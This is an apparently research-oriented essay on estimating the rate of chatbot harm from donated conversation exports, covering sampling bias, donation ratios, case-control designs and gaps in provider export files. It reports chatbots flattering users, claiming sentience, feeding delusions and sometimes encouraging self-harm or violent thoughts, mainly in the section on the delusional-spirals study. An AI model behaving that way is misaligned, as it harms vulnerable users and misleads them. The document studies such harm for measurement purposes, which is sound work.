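When a group is missing from the donations, researchers can still match population totals by giving another group extra weight. For example, they might use donors aged 18 to 24 to represent younger teenagers. But this assumes that a 14-year-old receives harmful replies at the same rate as a 20-year-old, and researchers can't test that assumption with the donated data.

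Without an assumption about the users a study can't reach, the data only place limits on the true rate. Suppose a study can't reach 20% of users and finds that 2% of the others received a harmful output. The true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% (0.8 × 2%), if nobody in the missing group received one, to 21.6%, if everyone did. A researcher who can defend the claim that the missing group's rate is at most three times as high as the others' can lower the upper limit to 2.8%. Another option is to estimate the rate only for a narrower group, such as adults on the study's panel who have personal ChatGPT accounts. This removes the coverage error, but the answer may no longer be the one a regulator needs.

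### Harm to third parties

People who use a chatbot to harm others are among the hardest to reach. Some may have ordinary accounts and could donate, but they have an obvious reason to refuse. Others have no export to donate because they use the developer interface or run a downloadable model on their own computer.

Donations from victims can't fill this gap. Researchers studying burglary can survey people whose homes were burgled. But if a pensioner who lost money to a fraudulent email written with ChatGPT donated a complete ChatGPT history, it would not include the email, because the only log of that output belongs to the fraudster.

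Missing even a tiny group of users can greatly distort an estimate of harm. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is a fraudster, and in a given month half of the fraudsters get usable help from the chatbot, while only 1 in 10,000 other users receives output of that kind. A sample without fraudsters would give a rate of 0.01% when the true rate is about 0.06%, so the study would miss about five sixths of the harm despite covering 99.9% of users.

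Donated exports can capture some accidental harm to third parties. A parent who asked about a baby's fever may well donate the conversation, and an LLM judge can score the reply. Workplace conversations are harder to reach. If a doctor uses ChatGPT for Healthcare to check a dose, the patient bears the risk, but the doctor can't export the conversation and the patient has no log of it. The same applies to job applicants when a recruiter uses ChatGPT Enterprise to compare them. A low rate of harm to others in donated exports is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

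### InVivoGPT and the heavy user

Researchers also exclude some users through eligibility rules. Karnam and colleagues, for example, required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They collected their dataset, InVivoGPT, between July 2025 and January 2026. It contains 825,672 turns from 300 donors, whose activity spanned 714 days on average.

The donors from outside the United States lived in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Of the 300, 61% were men, 44% were aged 25 to 34, and only four people were 65 or older. About 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus. In a questionnaire, 60% said they preferred AI tools to traditional search engines for finding information, and 45% listed medical advice among their main uses of ChatGPT.

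The threshold of 100 conversations excludes many ordinary users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella set no such threshold, and their median donor had 60 conversations, so the rule would have removed more than half of their sample. Milder rules also remove donors. Zaman and Hoque excluded donors with ten or fewer messages and kept 1,057 of the same 1,252 people.

The 90-day rule removes people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. In Ammari and colleagues' small study, signs of trouble such as frustration and rewritten prompts predicted that students would stop using it. If bad replies drive people away, long-term users will have had better replies than average. But the rule could also overrepresent harmful replies, because some are pleasant to read, and users whom the chatbot constantly flatters may stay for years.

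Heavy users' first few conversations are a poor substitute for those of the missing light users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. It found that people who became heavy users behaved differently from light users from the start, and that individuals changed little over time. Heavy users had longer conversations and wrote more about programming and professional texts, and less about travel, shopping and home repairs.

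A sample like InVivoGPT would probably overstate harms that take time to develop, such as emotional dependence or a false belief that the chatbot repeatedly confirms. Role-play made up 6.4% of its conversations and mental health 5.7%. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of donors treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month. In the 2025 study of OpenAI's logs, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games or role-play. The two studies used different units and categories, and Karnam and colleagues' topic labels were only 70% accurate, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The sample would also overstate the share of all users who have ever received a harmful output, because its donors had more opportunities to receive one.

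A study that recruits only regular users would miss harms that are concentrated among newcomers and occasional users. Someone might open ChatGPT once, during a medical emergency, and act on the first answer. A new user may not know that chatbots invent sources. The estimated rate of harm per conversation could be too high or too low, depending on which of these harms the researchers count.

Karnam and colleagues say they didn't intend to produce exact estimates for the population. But researchers who reuse a sample can easily overlook its limits. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) also used InVivoGPT, to study ChatGPT's memory. If both papers report the same pattern, that is not independent evidence that it holds for users in general.

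### WildChat and the units that do not belong

To show what long histories add, Karnam and colleagues compared InVivoGPT with WildChat, a collection of 4.7 million conversations. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models through a chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and demonstrations, in return for agreeing to have their chats recorded. They knew about the recording before they typed anything, whereas people who donate an export wrote most of it before they heard of the study.

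About 95% of WildChat's 2.64 million users had a single conversation, and only 837, or about 1 in 3,200, met InVivoGPT's eligibility rule. Karnam and colleagues drew 300 of these heavy users at random:

| | WildChat heavy users | InVivoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Turns | 327,597 | 825,672 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

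WildChat records only what people did on one website, and its users may have had long histories elsewhere, so it doesn't show that InVivoGPT's donors are among the most active 0.03% of chatbot users. Between a quarter and a half of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors had at least 100 conversations.

WildChat also identifies users by hashed IP address, a code that hides the internet address but stays the same each time the address appears. One person who uses a phone and a home computer can count as two users, and everyone in an office can count as one. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks by excluding addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 excluded addresses were about 0.2% of the total but accounted for 677,000 conversations, or 21%.

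This casts doubt on the comparison between the two groups of heavy users. Under Hicke and Tomlinson's limit of 161 conversations per address, 300 addresses could supply at most 48,300. The WildChat group had 125,495, so more than 60% of its conversations must have come from addresses above that limit. Some of these addresses may belong to one very active person, but others are probably offices, universities or programs. The difference between 2.6 and 6.0 turns may therefore be weak evidence of how heavy users of the two services talk to a chatbot.

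Programs sent a large share of the prompts in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson classed a conversation as templated if its first 500 characters appeared in at least 100 conversations, and 39% of the dataset met that definition. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat. Others are requests for synthetic training data or for labels on financial text. Most of the common templates surged after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left the later data out of their main analysis.

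Even without that period, WildChat represents typical light users poorly. Its least active users wrote about programming in 14.5% of conversations, compared with 5.1% for the least active Copilot users. WildChat as a whole was most similar to heavy Copilot use in subject and task.

Using WildChat to estimate harm in a particular country raises two further problems. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) selected 37,845 conversations whose metadata gave Australia as the country. This method would include a tourist in Sydney and miss an Australian whose connection ran through another country. Ma, Gero and colleagues also note that one released version of WildChat excludes conversations flagged as toxic, which probably explains why Hicke and Tomlinson started with about 3.2 million conversations and Karnam and colleagues with 4.7 million. If so, the filter removed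 about a third of the data, including many of the conversations most relevant to a study of harm.

Donated exports avoid the confusion over internet addresses because each file comes from one account, but they do not show who was typing when a family shares an account. A donor who does paid online tasks may also paste the same prompt hundreds of times. Those conversations belong in the sample if the aim is to measure everything the model produced, but a reply that only a script processed should not count in a measure of what people were exposed to, even if a judge would rate it as harmful.

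The concept of coverage error applies to donated conversations, with some changes. Researchers can compare chatbot users with the people they can recruit, as in a survey, but they must also check which accounts and conversations can enter the data. To study harm to third parties, they need more than a list of users, because the people at risk may never have used the chatbot.

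## Who donates, and how harm affects the decision

Most people a study can reach don't donate, which causes nonresponse error if they differ from donors in what the study measures. Pollsters have the same problem, but in a donation study, a harmful reply can itself change how willing someone is to donate the conversation containing it.

### From invitation to usable file

Many people agree to donate and then don't. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 913 German Facebook users, who were asked for two small files covering the past three months. Of these users, 725 were willing to donate, and the researchers received files they could match to 345 of them. The abstract puts the success rate among willing users at about a third, but 345 out of 725 is 48%. Of the 41 people who explained why they had failed, 83% described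 a technical problem. The conditions were favourable, because everyone on this survey panel had already let the panel install tracking software on a computer or phone.

Hase and Haim (*Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, 2024) asked 345 students and 2,039 members of an online panel in Germany for their social media data, with even larger losses. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (*Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, 2025) surveyed 2,086 people aged 50 or over from a Dutch panel that draws its members at random from the population register. They asked those with a suitable phone for its record of their steps or distance travelled. Of the 606 who were willing, 354 started the procedure and 256 completed it.

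Studies of chatbot users have comparable losses. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and obtained logs from 237. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe a study on Prolific in which 2,884 people passed the screening questions and 767 donated their ChatGPT history. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) reused data from an earlier survey of 303 people who used Character.AI or Replika, a companion app. Of these, 167 consented to donate, but 37 sent only screenshots of conversation fragments, leaving 130 with usable transcripts.

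| Study | People | Agreed | Gave usable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues, Facebook | 913 | 79% | 38% |
| Hase and Haim, students | 345 | 63% | 20% |
| Hase and Haim, online panel | 2,039 | 52% | 12% |
| Keusch and colleagues, older adults | 2,086 | 29% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI | 1,131 | not given | 21% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, ChatGPT | 2,884 | not given | 27% |
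| Nguyen and colleagues, companion apps | 303 | 55% | 43% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because some studies screened people before counting them. Donation rates typically don't exceed 25% when researchers ask for donations at the end of a survey, according to *Can't Get Enough Data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers may then discard some of the transcripts they receive. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 because they consisted only of role-play, leaving 114 from 110 people. They found signs of harm to the user or the user's relationships in 12 of these (10.5%). If the role-play transcripts contained no such signs, the rate for all donated transcripts would be 7.7%.

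In a Swiss experiment, 91.7% of 205 participants agreed to donate their anonymised chatbot conversations for training an open-source model. For *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming ballots, placed it inside an online survey, and asked for the donation afterwards. The participants had no file to request, and they had written the messages minutes earlier for a study. So people don't seem to object to sharing chatbot conversations as such. An export takes more work and can contain years of private messages, and either could explain why so many more people drop out when asked for one.

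Some studies collect too little data to assess the effect of dropout. Karnam and colleagues required participants to donate their conversations before answering the questionnaire. Anyone who read the instructions and left therefore answered no questions, so the researchers can't compare these people with the donors. They could have asked the questions first with little extra effort.

### How donors differ from other people

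Hase and Haim compared donors with everyone who answered their survey. The share of people with a given characteristic differed between the two groups by an average of 7 percentage points among the students and 6 in the panel. Donors were further to the left politically and had better technical skills. In the panel, they also worried less about privacy and used social media more. Age, gender, education and income showed no consistent differences, so a sample of donors can resemble the population demographically and still differ from it in other ways.

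The Dutch donors, by contrast, were clearly younger, richer and better educated than the full sample. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites evidence that donation behaviour and the resulting bias vary between online services, so results for Facebook or step counts may not apply to ChatGPT.

The most relevant evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured the well-being of all 1,131 respondents before some donated. With nine other characteristics held constant, each one-unit drop in well-being was associated with about 21% higher odds of donating (95% interval: 7% to 38%). Each one-unit increase in willingness to confide in chatbots was associated with 46% higher odds. In the regression, more intensive users were less likely to donate, but the accompanying text states the opposite.

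In this study, people with lower well-being were somewhat more likely to donate. Someone two units lower in well-being than a typical respondent would have about a 28% chance of donating, compared with 21% for the typical respondent, making them 1.3 times as likely to donate. Low well-being also doesn't mean that someone received a harmful reply.

Distress doesn't prevent people from donating. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) found that 195 of 766 donors (25%) had at least moderate symptoms of depression. But without scores for the people who dropped out, we can't tell whether depressed people were more or less likely to donate than others.

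Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues later asked their 767 donors for a second dataset, the record of their paid tasks on Prolific. The 425 who provided it had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't (medians of 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day). This is only weak evidence about who agreed to the first request, because all 767 had already agreed to share their conversations.

The same study shows how hard it is to detect selection by comparing donors with a survey. Of the donors with usable task records, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one paid study. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% said they had ever used AI for this, or 14% when the researchers used a method that hides individual answers. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, as all the donors did. Even if everyone who had used AI on a study was a weekly user, they would make up only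 about 22% of weekly users. The rest of the gap could come from survey respondents forgetting or not admitting their use, from software wrongly flagging donors' conversations, or from people who rely heavily on ChatGPT being more willing to donate.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

Hase and Haim tested three ways to recruit a larger and less selective group of donors. They randomly assigned students to receive personal help with requesting their data, personal help with uploading it, or only written instructions. The donation rate was 24% among students who received only written instructions, compared with 19% and 16% in the two groups that received help. The help was compulsory, so it may have felt like another appointment. The student experiment was smaller than planned, which makes these differences uncertain.

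In both samples, the researchers offered some people an analysis of their own media use. The offer barely changed the donation rate, which was 21% against 19% among students and 12% in both panel groups. In the panel, they also showed some people a video about how donations could help society with problems such as fake news, and 12% donated with or without it. Neither the analysis nor the video made the donors more similar to the other respondents.

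Other changes to the request have worked no better. Keusch and colleagues told some Facebook users that donating would make their survey answers more valuable, and told others that their answers would be less valuable without a donation. The wording had no effect. In the Dutch study, showing people an example of the data they would share lowered their willingness to donate by about 5 percentage points. *Improving Participation in Data Donation Studies* (2025) systematically reviews the research on what makes people donate. Raising participation is worthwhile, but it reduces bias only if it brings in the kinds of people who were missing.

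Some students told Hase and Haim's recruiters that they wouldn't donate because they never used the platforms for news, so their data were "unimportant". A study advertised as research into dangerous chatbot advice could similarly deter people who have only asked for recipes. Their exports are just as necessary for estimating the rate of harm, and researchers should say so in the invitation.

### The donation ratio

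The donation ratio, *r*, is the probability that an affected user donates divided by the probability that an unaffected user does. Let *p* be the true share of users who are affected, meaning that they received at least one harmful output in the study period. If an unaffected user donates with probability *q*, an affected user donates with probability *rq*. Among *N* users there will be, on average, *Nprq* affected donors and *N*(1 − *p*)*q* unaffected ones. The expected share of donors who are affected is therefore

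*s* = *Nprq* / (*Nprq* + *N*(1 − *p*)*q*) = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

| Donation ratio | Donors affected if the true rate is 0.15% | Donors affected if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 43% |

When harm is rare, the estimated share of users affected is almost exactly *r* times the true share, where *r* is the donation rate of affected users divided by that of everyone else. A researcher who finds harm among 0.45% of donors can't tell whether 0.45% of users are affected and donate at the same rate as everyone else, or 0.15% are affected and are three times as likely to donate.

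Solving for *p* gives the true rate behind an observed share:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, 35% of donors had at least one high-risk health conversation. If users with such conversations were three times as likely to donate as other users, the true share among the users the researchers could reach would be 15%. If they were only 0.3 times as likely, it would be 64%. Differences that large seem unlikely for this kind of harm, because many users probably never noticed that the advice was unsafe. But people with health problems may be more or less inclined to donate for other reasons, so the two groups may not donate at the same rate.

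Since *q* cancels out of the formula, a higher response rate doesn't by itself remove the bias. It does limit how large *r* can be, because nobody can donate with a probability above 1. For a rare harm, *r* could be as high as about 8 if 12% of users donate, but no higher than 1.25 if 80% do. Even an 80% response rate doesn't stop *r* from falling to zero. If 0.15% of users are affected, all of them could be among the 20% who refuse, and the study would find no harm.

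### Why harm might raise or lower the ratio

People hurt by a chatbot may donate because they are angry at the company or want to be heard. There is some evidence for anger as a motive. Among Facebook users who had agreed to donate, those with less trust in Facebook were more likely to succeed in donating. (One sentence in the paper's results reverses this, but the abstract and the reported effect support it.) In the Dutch study, willing people with less trust in technology companies were also more likely to start the donation.

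Shame, fear and illness can instead make people less likely to donate. A person who followed absurd advice, or who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, may not want strangers to read the conversation. Others may fear that the researchers will judge them or call the police. Severe illness can make a procedure with a dozen steps impossible, even for someone who wants to take part.

These motives can affect different stages of a donation. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage:

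*r* = *r*(agree) × *r*(start) × *r*(finish)

In the Dutch study, people with a chronic illness were about 6 percentage points more likely to agree to donate, other things being equal. Among those who agreed, people whose health limited their activities were less likely to start. The final donors were healthier than the full sample, partly because they were younger. If affected users were 1.3 times as likely as others to agree, 0.6 times as likely to start after agreeing, and equally likely to finish after starting, they would be 0.78 times as likely to donate. A study that measured only willingness would then wrongly conclude that affected users were overrepresented among donors.

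The ratio can change over time, because someone in the middle of a crisis may ignore the invitation and then volunteer a year later. It may also differ between harms, so researchers can't use a ratio measured for bad medical advice to correct an estimate for encouragement of self-harm.

Researchers could estimate *r* directly by asking everyone about harm before requesting the export, then comparing donation rates between those who report it and those who don't. This could work for fairly common harms that people recognise and are willing to report, but it fails for rare ones. A harm that affects 0.15% of users would be expected in only four of the 2,884 people eligible for the ChatGPT study on Prolific. For such harms, researchers using the donations alone can at most show how the estimate changes across a plausible range of ratios.

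A rate per conversation requires more than this one ratio. If user *i* has *nᵢ* conversations, *hᵢ* of them harmful, and donates with probability *dᵢ*, the rate in a large donated sample will be close to

Σ*dᵢhᵢ* / Σ*dᵢnᵢ*

Heavy users account for most of both sums, so the estimate can be wrong even if affected and unaffected users are equally likely to donate. For example, the affected users who donate may have unusually long histories.

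### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, expresses the same problem as a correlation. The error of a sample average is exactly

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here *N* is the number of people in the population, *n* is the number in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured variable in the population. The correlation across the population between being in the sample and the measured variable is ρ, which is zero on average in a simple random sample but may not be in a sample of volunteers.

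Take a chatbot with 800 million users, of whom 0.15% are affected, and a study with 1,252 donors, the number in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample. The standard deviation is √(0.0015 × 0.9985), or 0.0387, and the square root in the formula is about 799. For the estimate to double from 0.15% to 0.30%, the error must be 0.0015. The correlation that produces this error is

ρ = 0.0015 / (799 × 0.0387) ≈ 0.00005

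A correlation of 0.00005 between harm and donation means that affected users are twice as likely to donate as others. The correlation is so small because only about 1 user in 640,000 donates, which limits how strongly donation can correlate with anything.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice in a large survey. The correlation between voting for Trump and reporting a choice was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make people more confident in a biased estimate.

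Chance matters at least as much as bias in the example with 1,252 donors. The expected number of affected donors would be 1.9 at a ratio of 1 and 3.8 at a ratio of 2, and researchers couldn't reliably tell the two ratios apart from counts that small. With 100,000 donors, the expected numbers would be 150 and 300, and bias would far outweigh chance.

Meng also shows that, for a fixed correlation, a larger population makes the bias larger relative to the random error of a simple random sample. Estimates for a more popular chatbot aren't necessarily worse, though. If affected users are twice as likely to donate, the estimate of a rare harm will be about double the true rate whether the chatbot has 8 million users or 800 million, and only the correlation will differ. The donation ratio is easier to use when planning a study, because a researcher can judge whether a ratio of 2 is plausible but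 has little basis for judging a correlation of 0.00005.

### The delusion study

Some researchers deliberately select people whom a chatbot has harmed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026, Moore, Anthis and colleagues wanted to learn what happens in conversations that feed a user's delusions. A random sample would have been a very inefficient way to find such conversations.

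An online survey ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The invitation described a study of how chatbots interact with users and whether they sometimes cause harm unintentionally. It reached people through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. Other logs came through journalists, relatives or the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI.

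The researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, eight logs in languages other than English, and files that were hard to read, such as images. The logs of the 19 remaining users contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, most conversations were with GPT-4o. Only four participants gave their age and gender.

A language model then labelled every message using 28 codes, which the researchers checked against their own labels on a sample. Among the main results:

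- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.
- The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%.
- After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.
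- Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.
- Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages.

The paper's introduction and a figure caption give the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged those violent thoughts as a third, but the main text gives it as 17%. The 17% is probably a mistake, because the same caption gives 16.7% as the share in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. Neither 33.3% nor 16.7% corresponds to a whole number of messages out of 82, so the percentages must come from a slightly different count or some kind of average.

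All these percentages describe conversations that people had already identified as harmful. The 9.9% is evidence that chatbots sometimes respond very badly to people in crisis, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT encourages self-harm in a tenth of all conversations about suicide. People who got a sensible answer and felt better had little reason to join a support group for victims of AI, and journalists had little reason to write about them.

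The selection also affects comparisons within the logs. The chatbot claimed feelings or sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, but this figure follows partly from the selection rule. The codes that counted as evidence of delusion included the chatbot's own claims of sentience as well as the user's beliefs, so a log with such claims was more likely to qualify. The researchers also chose their 28 codes partly because those codes were common in these logs.

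The participants are probably not typical even of people with delusions. Most had come to see the experience as harmful. Someone who still believes the delusion might never answer such an advertisement, but might be eager to donate to a study with a different title. Two of the 19 had felt a need to share their supposed discoveries with authorities such as scientific institutions or the media, and someone with that need might see a university's request for ChatGPT histories as a chance to do so.

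A single donor like the participants in the delusion study could change the result of an ordinary study. Those participants averaged about 20,600 messages each, of which roughly half would be chatbot replies. If 21.2% of those replies claimed sentience, each person would have received around 2,200 such claims. Karnam and colleagues' 300 donors had 825,672 replies between them. Adding one person with an average history from the delusion study would bring the share of replies claiming sentience to at least 0.26%, even if no other donor had received one.

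### Adding a comparison group

Without a comparison group, these logs can't show what distinguishes a delusional spiral from an ordinary long conversation. Flattery and encouragement appeared in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages, but they might be just as common in ordinary conversations. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues did compare groups of donors, and found similar overall scores for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement): 3.86 for donors with at least moderate symptoms of depression and 3.83 for the others. The groups differed more in how often they sought support, which they did in 11.3% and 5.3% of conversations in the analysed subset, respectively.

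A case-control study would apply this approach to delusions. The researchers would start with people who had developed a delusion (the cases) and recruit similar chatbot users who had not (the controls). They would then compare how often each group had encountered some earlier behaviour by the chatbot. Suppose they recruited four controls for each of 19 cases and found the following invented numbers:

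| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claimed sentience early on | 15 | 19 |
| No such claim | 4 | 57 |
| Total | 19 | 76 |

The odds of being a case are 15/19 among users who received the claim and 4/57 among those who did not. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

(15 × 57) / (19 × 4) = 11.25

This design works even though the researchers selected people by whether they had been harmed. If cases are *r* times as likely to enter the study as controls, the odds of being a case are *r* times too high in both rows, so *r* cancels in the odds ratio. When the harm is rare, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the two risks.

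The study would still not show how many ChatGPT users develop delusions. Cases make up 20% of the sample only because the researchers chose four controls for each. With eight controls per case and the same pattern of claims, cases would make up 11%, but the odds ratio would still be 11.25. To estimate prevalence, the researchers would need a separate sample not selected for harm. The small number of cases also makes the odds ratio imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 38.

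The donation ratio cancels out of the odds ratio only if it is the same in both rows. A delusion is more newsworthy if the chatbot declared itself alive than if it only agreed too often. If cases with such a declaration were twice as likely to come forward as other cases, an observed odds ratio of 11.25 would correspond to a true one of about 5.6. The researchers would also have to stop using the chatbot's claims of sentience to decide who counts as a case.

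Choosing controls would be difficult. They should come from the same population as the cases, have used similar models in the same period, and have had a similar amount of conversation before the point of comparison, since a user with 20,000 messages has had more chances to receive any given reply. The researchers should count only what the chatbot wrote before the delusion began. Otherwise they might mistake its response to a delusion for a cause. Full exports with dates would help, though the logs may not show exactly when the delusion started.

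Nonresponse error applies to donated conversations almost unchanged, because people still decide whether to take part. Separating compliance from consent is a useful addition, since harm can make someone more willing to donate but less able to finish. For rates per conversation, researchers must also consider how much of the chatbot's output is lost with each person who declines.

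## What the exported file leaves out

Even people who donate willingly may hand over an incomplete record. The provider may leave material out of the export, the user may have deleted conversations, and the researchers may remove text when they clean the data. Any of these losses can hide a harmful output, or the fact that made it harmful, so researchers should audit the files before anyone scores them.

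### What each provider includes

The table summarises exports from personal accounts as of December 2026. It draws on the providers' help pages and, for ChatGPT, what researchers found in donated files.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted chats | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Temporary or unsaved chats | Missing unless the user saved them | Missing | Missing if the user turned off activity saving |
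| Chats older than 18 months | Included | Not stated | Missing by default |
| Regenerated answers | Included as branches | Not stated | Not stated |
| Uploaded files | Included | Missing | Included |
| Voice | Not stated | Recordings the user shared with Anthropic | Audio and transcripts, if activity saving is on |
| Saved memory | Updates appear inside conversations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hidden instructions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
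| Tool results | Appear as messages | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model label | Included | Not stated | Not stated |

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore it. Archived chats stay in the account.

ChatGPT's temporary chats don't enter the history unless the user saves them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days (*Temporary chat in ChatGPT*). People probably use this mode for the subjects they most want to keep private, so the missing chats are unlikely to resemble the rest. Claude has a similar incognito mode, but on business plans these chats appear in the export available to the organisation's owner (Anthropic, *Use incognito chats*), so an employer can obtain conversations that the employee cannot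 donate.

Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists conversations, account data and voice recordings as part of the export, but not the original files users uploaded. If someone uploaded a photo of a mole and Claude called it harmless, a judge would see Claude's answer but not the photo.

To export Gemini chats, users have to select their "My Activity" records, as Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* explains. Google deletes this activity after 18 months by default, so an export requested today would normally begin in mid-2025. If the user has turned activity saving off, Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours but doesn't add them to the activity record.

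Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025), a personal blog post, reports that in July 2025 the Gemini export was one flat list of single questions and answers, without titles or conversation IDs. Unless Google has changed this, researchers have to guess from the timestamps which entries belong together, and can't reliably calculate a rate per conversation. University of Georgia's *Exporting and Importing Saved Gemini Conversations* tells users to switch the file format to JSON to get the full output, so a donor who misses that step may send incomplete replies.

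None of the three export pages mentions the system prompt. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier chats, which ChatGPT can also use. ChatGPT's export page doesn't mention these either. A judge can still score a reply without them, but researchers may be unable to explain why ChatGPT gave it or to reproduce it by resending the same prompt.

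### Branches in a ChatGPT file

A ChatGPT conversation looks like a single thread on the screen, but the export stores it as a branching graph, according to Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes the same kind of structure for a different dataset. The first prompt is the root, any message can have several replies, and each path from the root is a thread.

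In the ChatGPT file, the "mapping" field holds the messages. Each entry has its own ID, the ID of its parent and the IDs of its children, along with the text, the time and, for replies, the model. Another field, "current_node", identifies the last message on the branch that the user had open. A regenerated answer becomes a second child of the same prompt, and an edited prompt becomes a second child of the message before it. The old versions stay in the file.

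Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and the first answer gives a dose ten times too high. The parent finds this odd, regenerates the answer, gets the right dose and asks a follow-up question.

| Message | Parent | On the final branch? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about the dose | None | Yes |
| 2. First answer, ten times too high | 1 | No |
| 3. Regenerated answer, correct | 1 | Yes |
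| 4. Question about repeating the dose | 3 | Yes |
| 5. Answer, correct | 4 | Yes |

A simple script starts at message 5 and follows the parent links back through 4 and 3 to 1. It finds two safe answers from ChatGPT but misses a third, which was dangerous. If the study scores each conversation by its worst reply, it will classify this high-risk conversation as safe.

Users don't abandon branches at random. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how students rephrased their questions, added context or started again when ChatGPT's answers failed. Abandoned branches therefore probably contain more than their share of the errors users noticed, and leaving them out can make a chatbot look better than it was. But reading only the final branch can also make it look worse. If ChatGPT refuses four versions of a dangerous request and complies with the fifth, the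 final branch contains the harmful answer and none of the refusals.

A study of what ChatGPT showed its users should count every answer once, whichever branch it is on. Treating each path as a separate conversation would count shared messages more than once. A study of the advice people ended up with could reasonably use only the final branch, but researchers should report that choice, because someone may have acted on the first answer before asking for another.

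The graph also contains messages to and from ChatGPT's tools, which a script will lose if it keeps only prompts and replies. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash and colleagues used these messages to reconstruct ChatGPT's memory. They searched for confirmations from a tool called "bio", then followed the parent links back to the saved text and the prompt that led to it. They found 2,050 memory entries in the exports of 65 of 80 donors, and only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. Users can edit or delete memories later, so these updates don't prove what ChatGPT had in its memory when it wrote a particular reply.

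OpenAI notes that larger exports may split conversations into several numbered files. A script that opens only one file would lose data mainly from the heaviest users.

### How well companies answer access requests

Researchers have little evidence on whether chatbot exports are complete, but other platforms have a poor record. Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, collected the experiences of twelve donation projects with services such as Facebook, TikTok, Netflix and YouTube. In all twelve, the researchers could not tell whether the files were complete, because the companies don't publish a full list of what they collect. Some participants noticed missing data. Facebook and Twitter exports used to leave out the posts people had seen, but later versions included them.

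Companies also record some things wrongly. One Google file contained a 200-kilometre journey on foot that took 30 minutes. Google's software had inferred the mode of travel, and the researchers couldn't correct such mistakes because they didn't know how the software worked. Chat exports largely avoid this problem because they contain the replies themselves, but a reply may be missing.

The law may entitle users to more than the export button provides. Hase and colleagues argue that a download tool must never limit a user's right to all the personal data a company processes. If they are right, a user could ask OpenAI for a safety summary, or for a temporary chat it still holds. A few donors could test this by requesting both.

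### What donors delete

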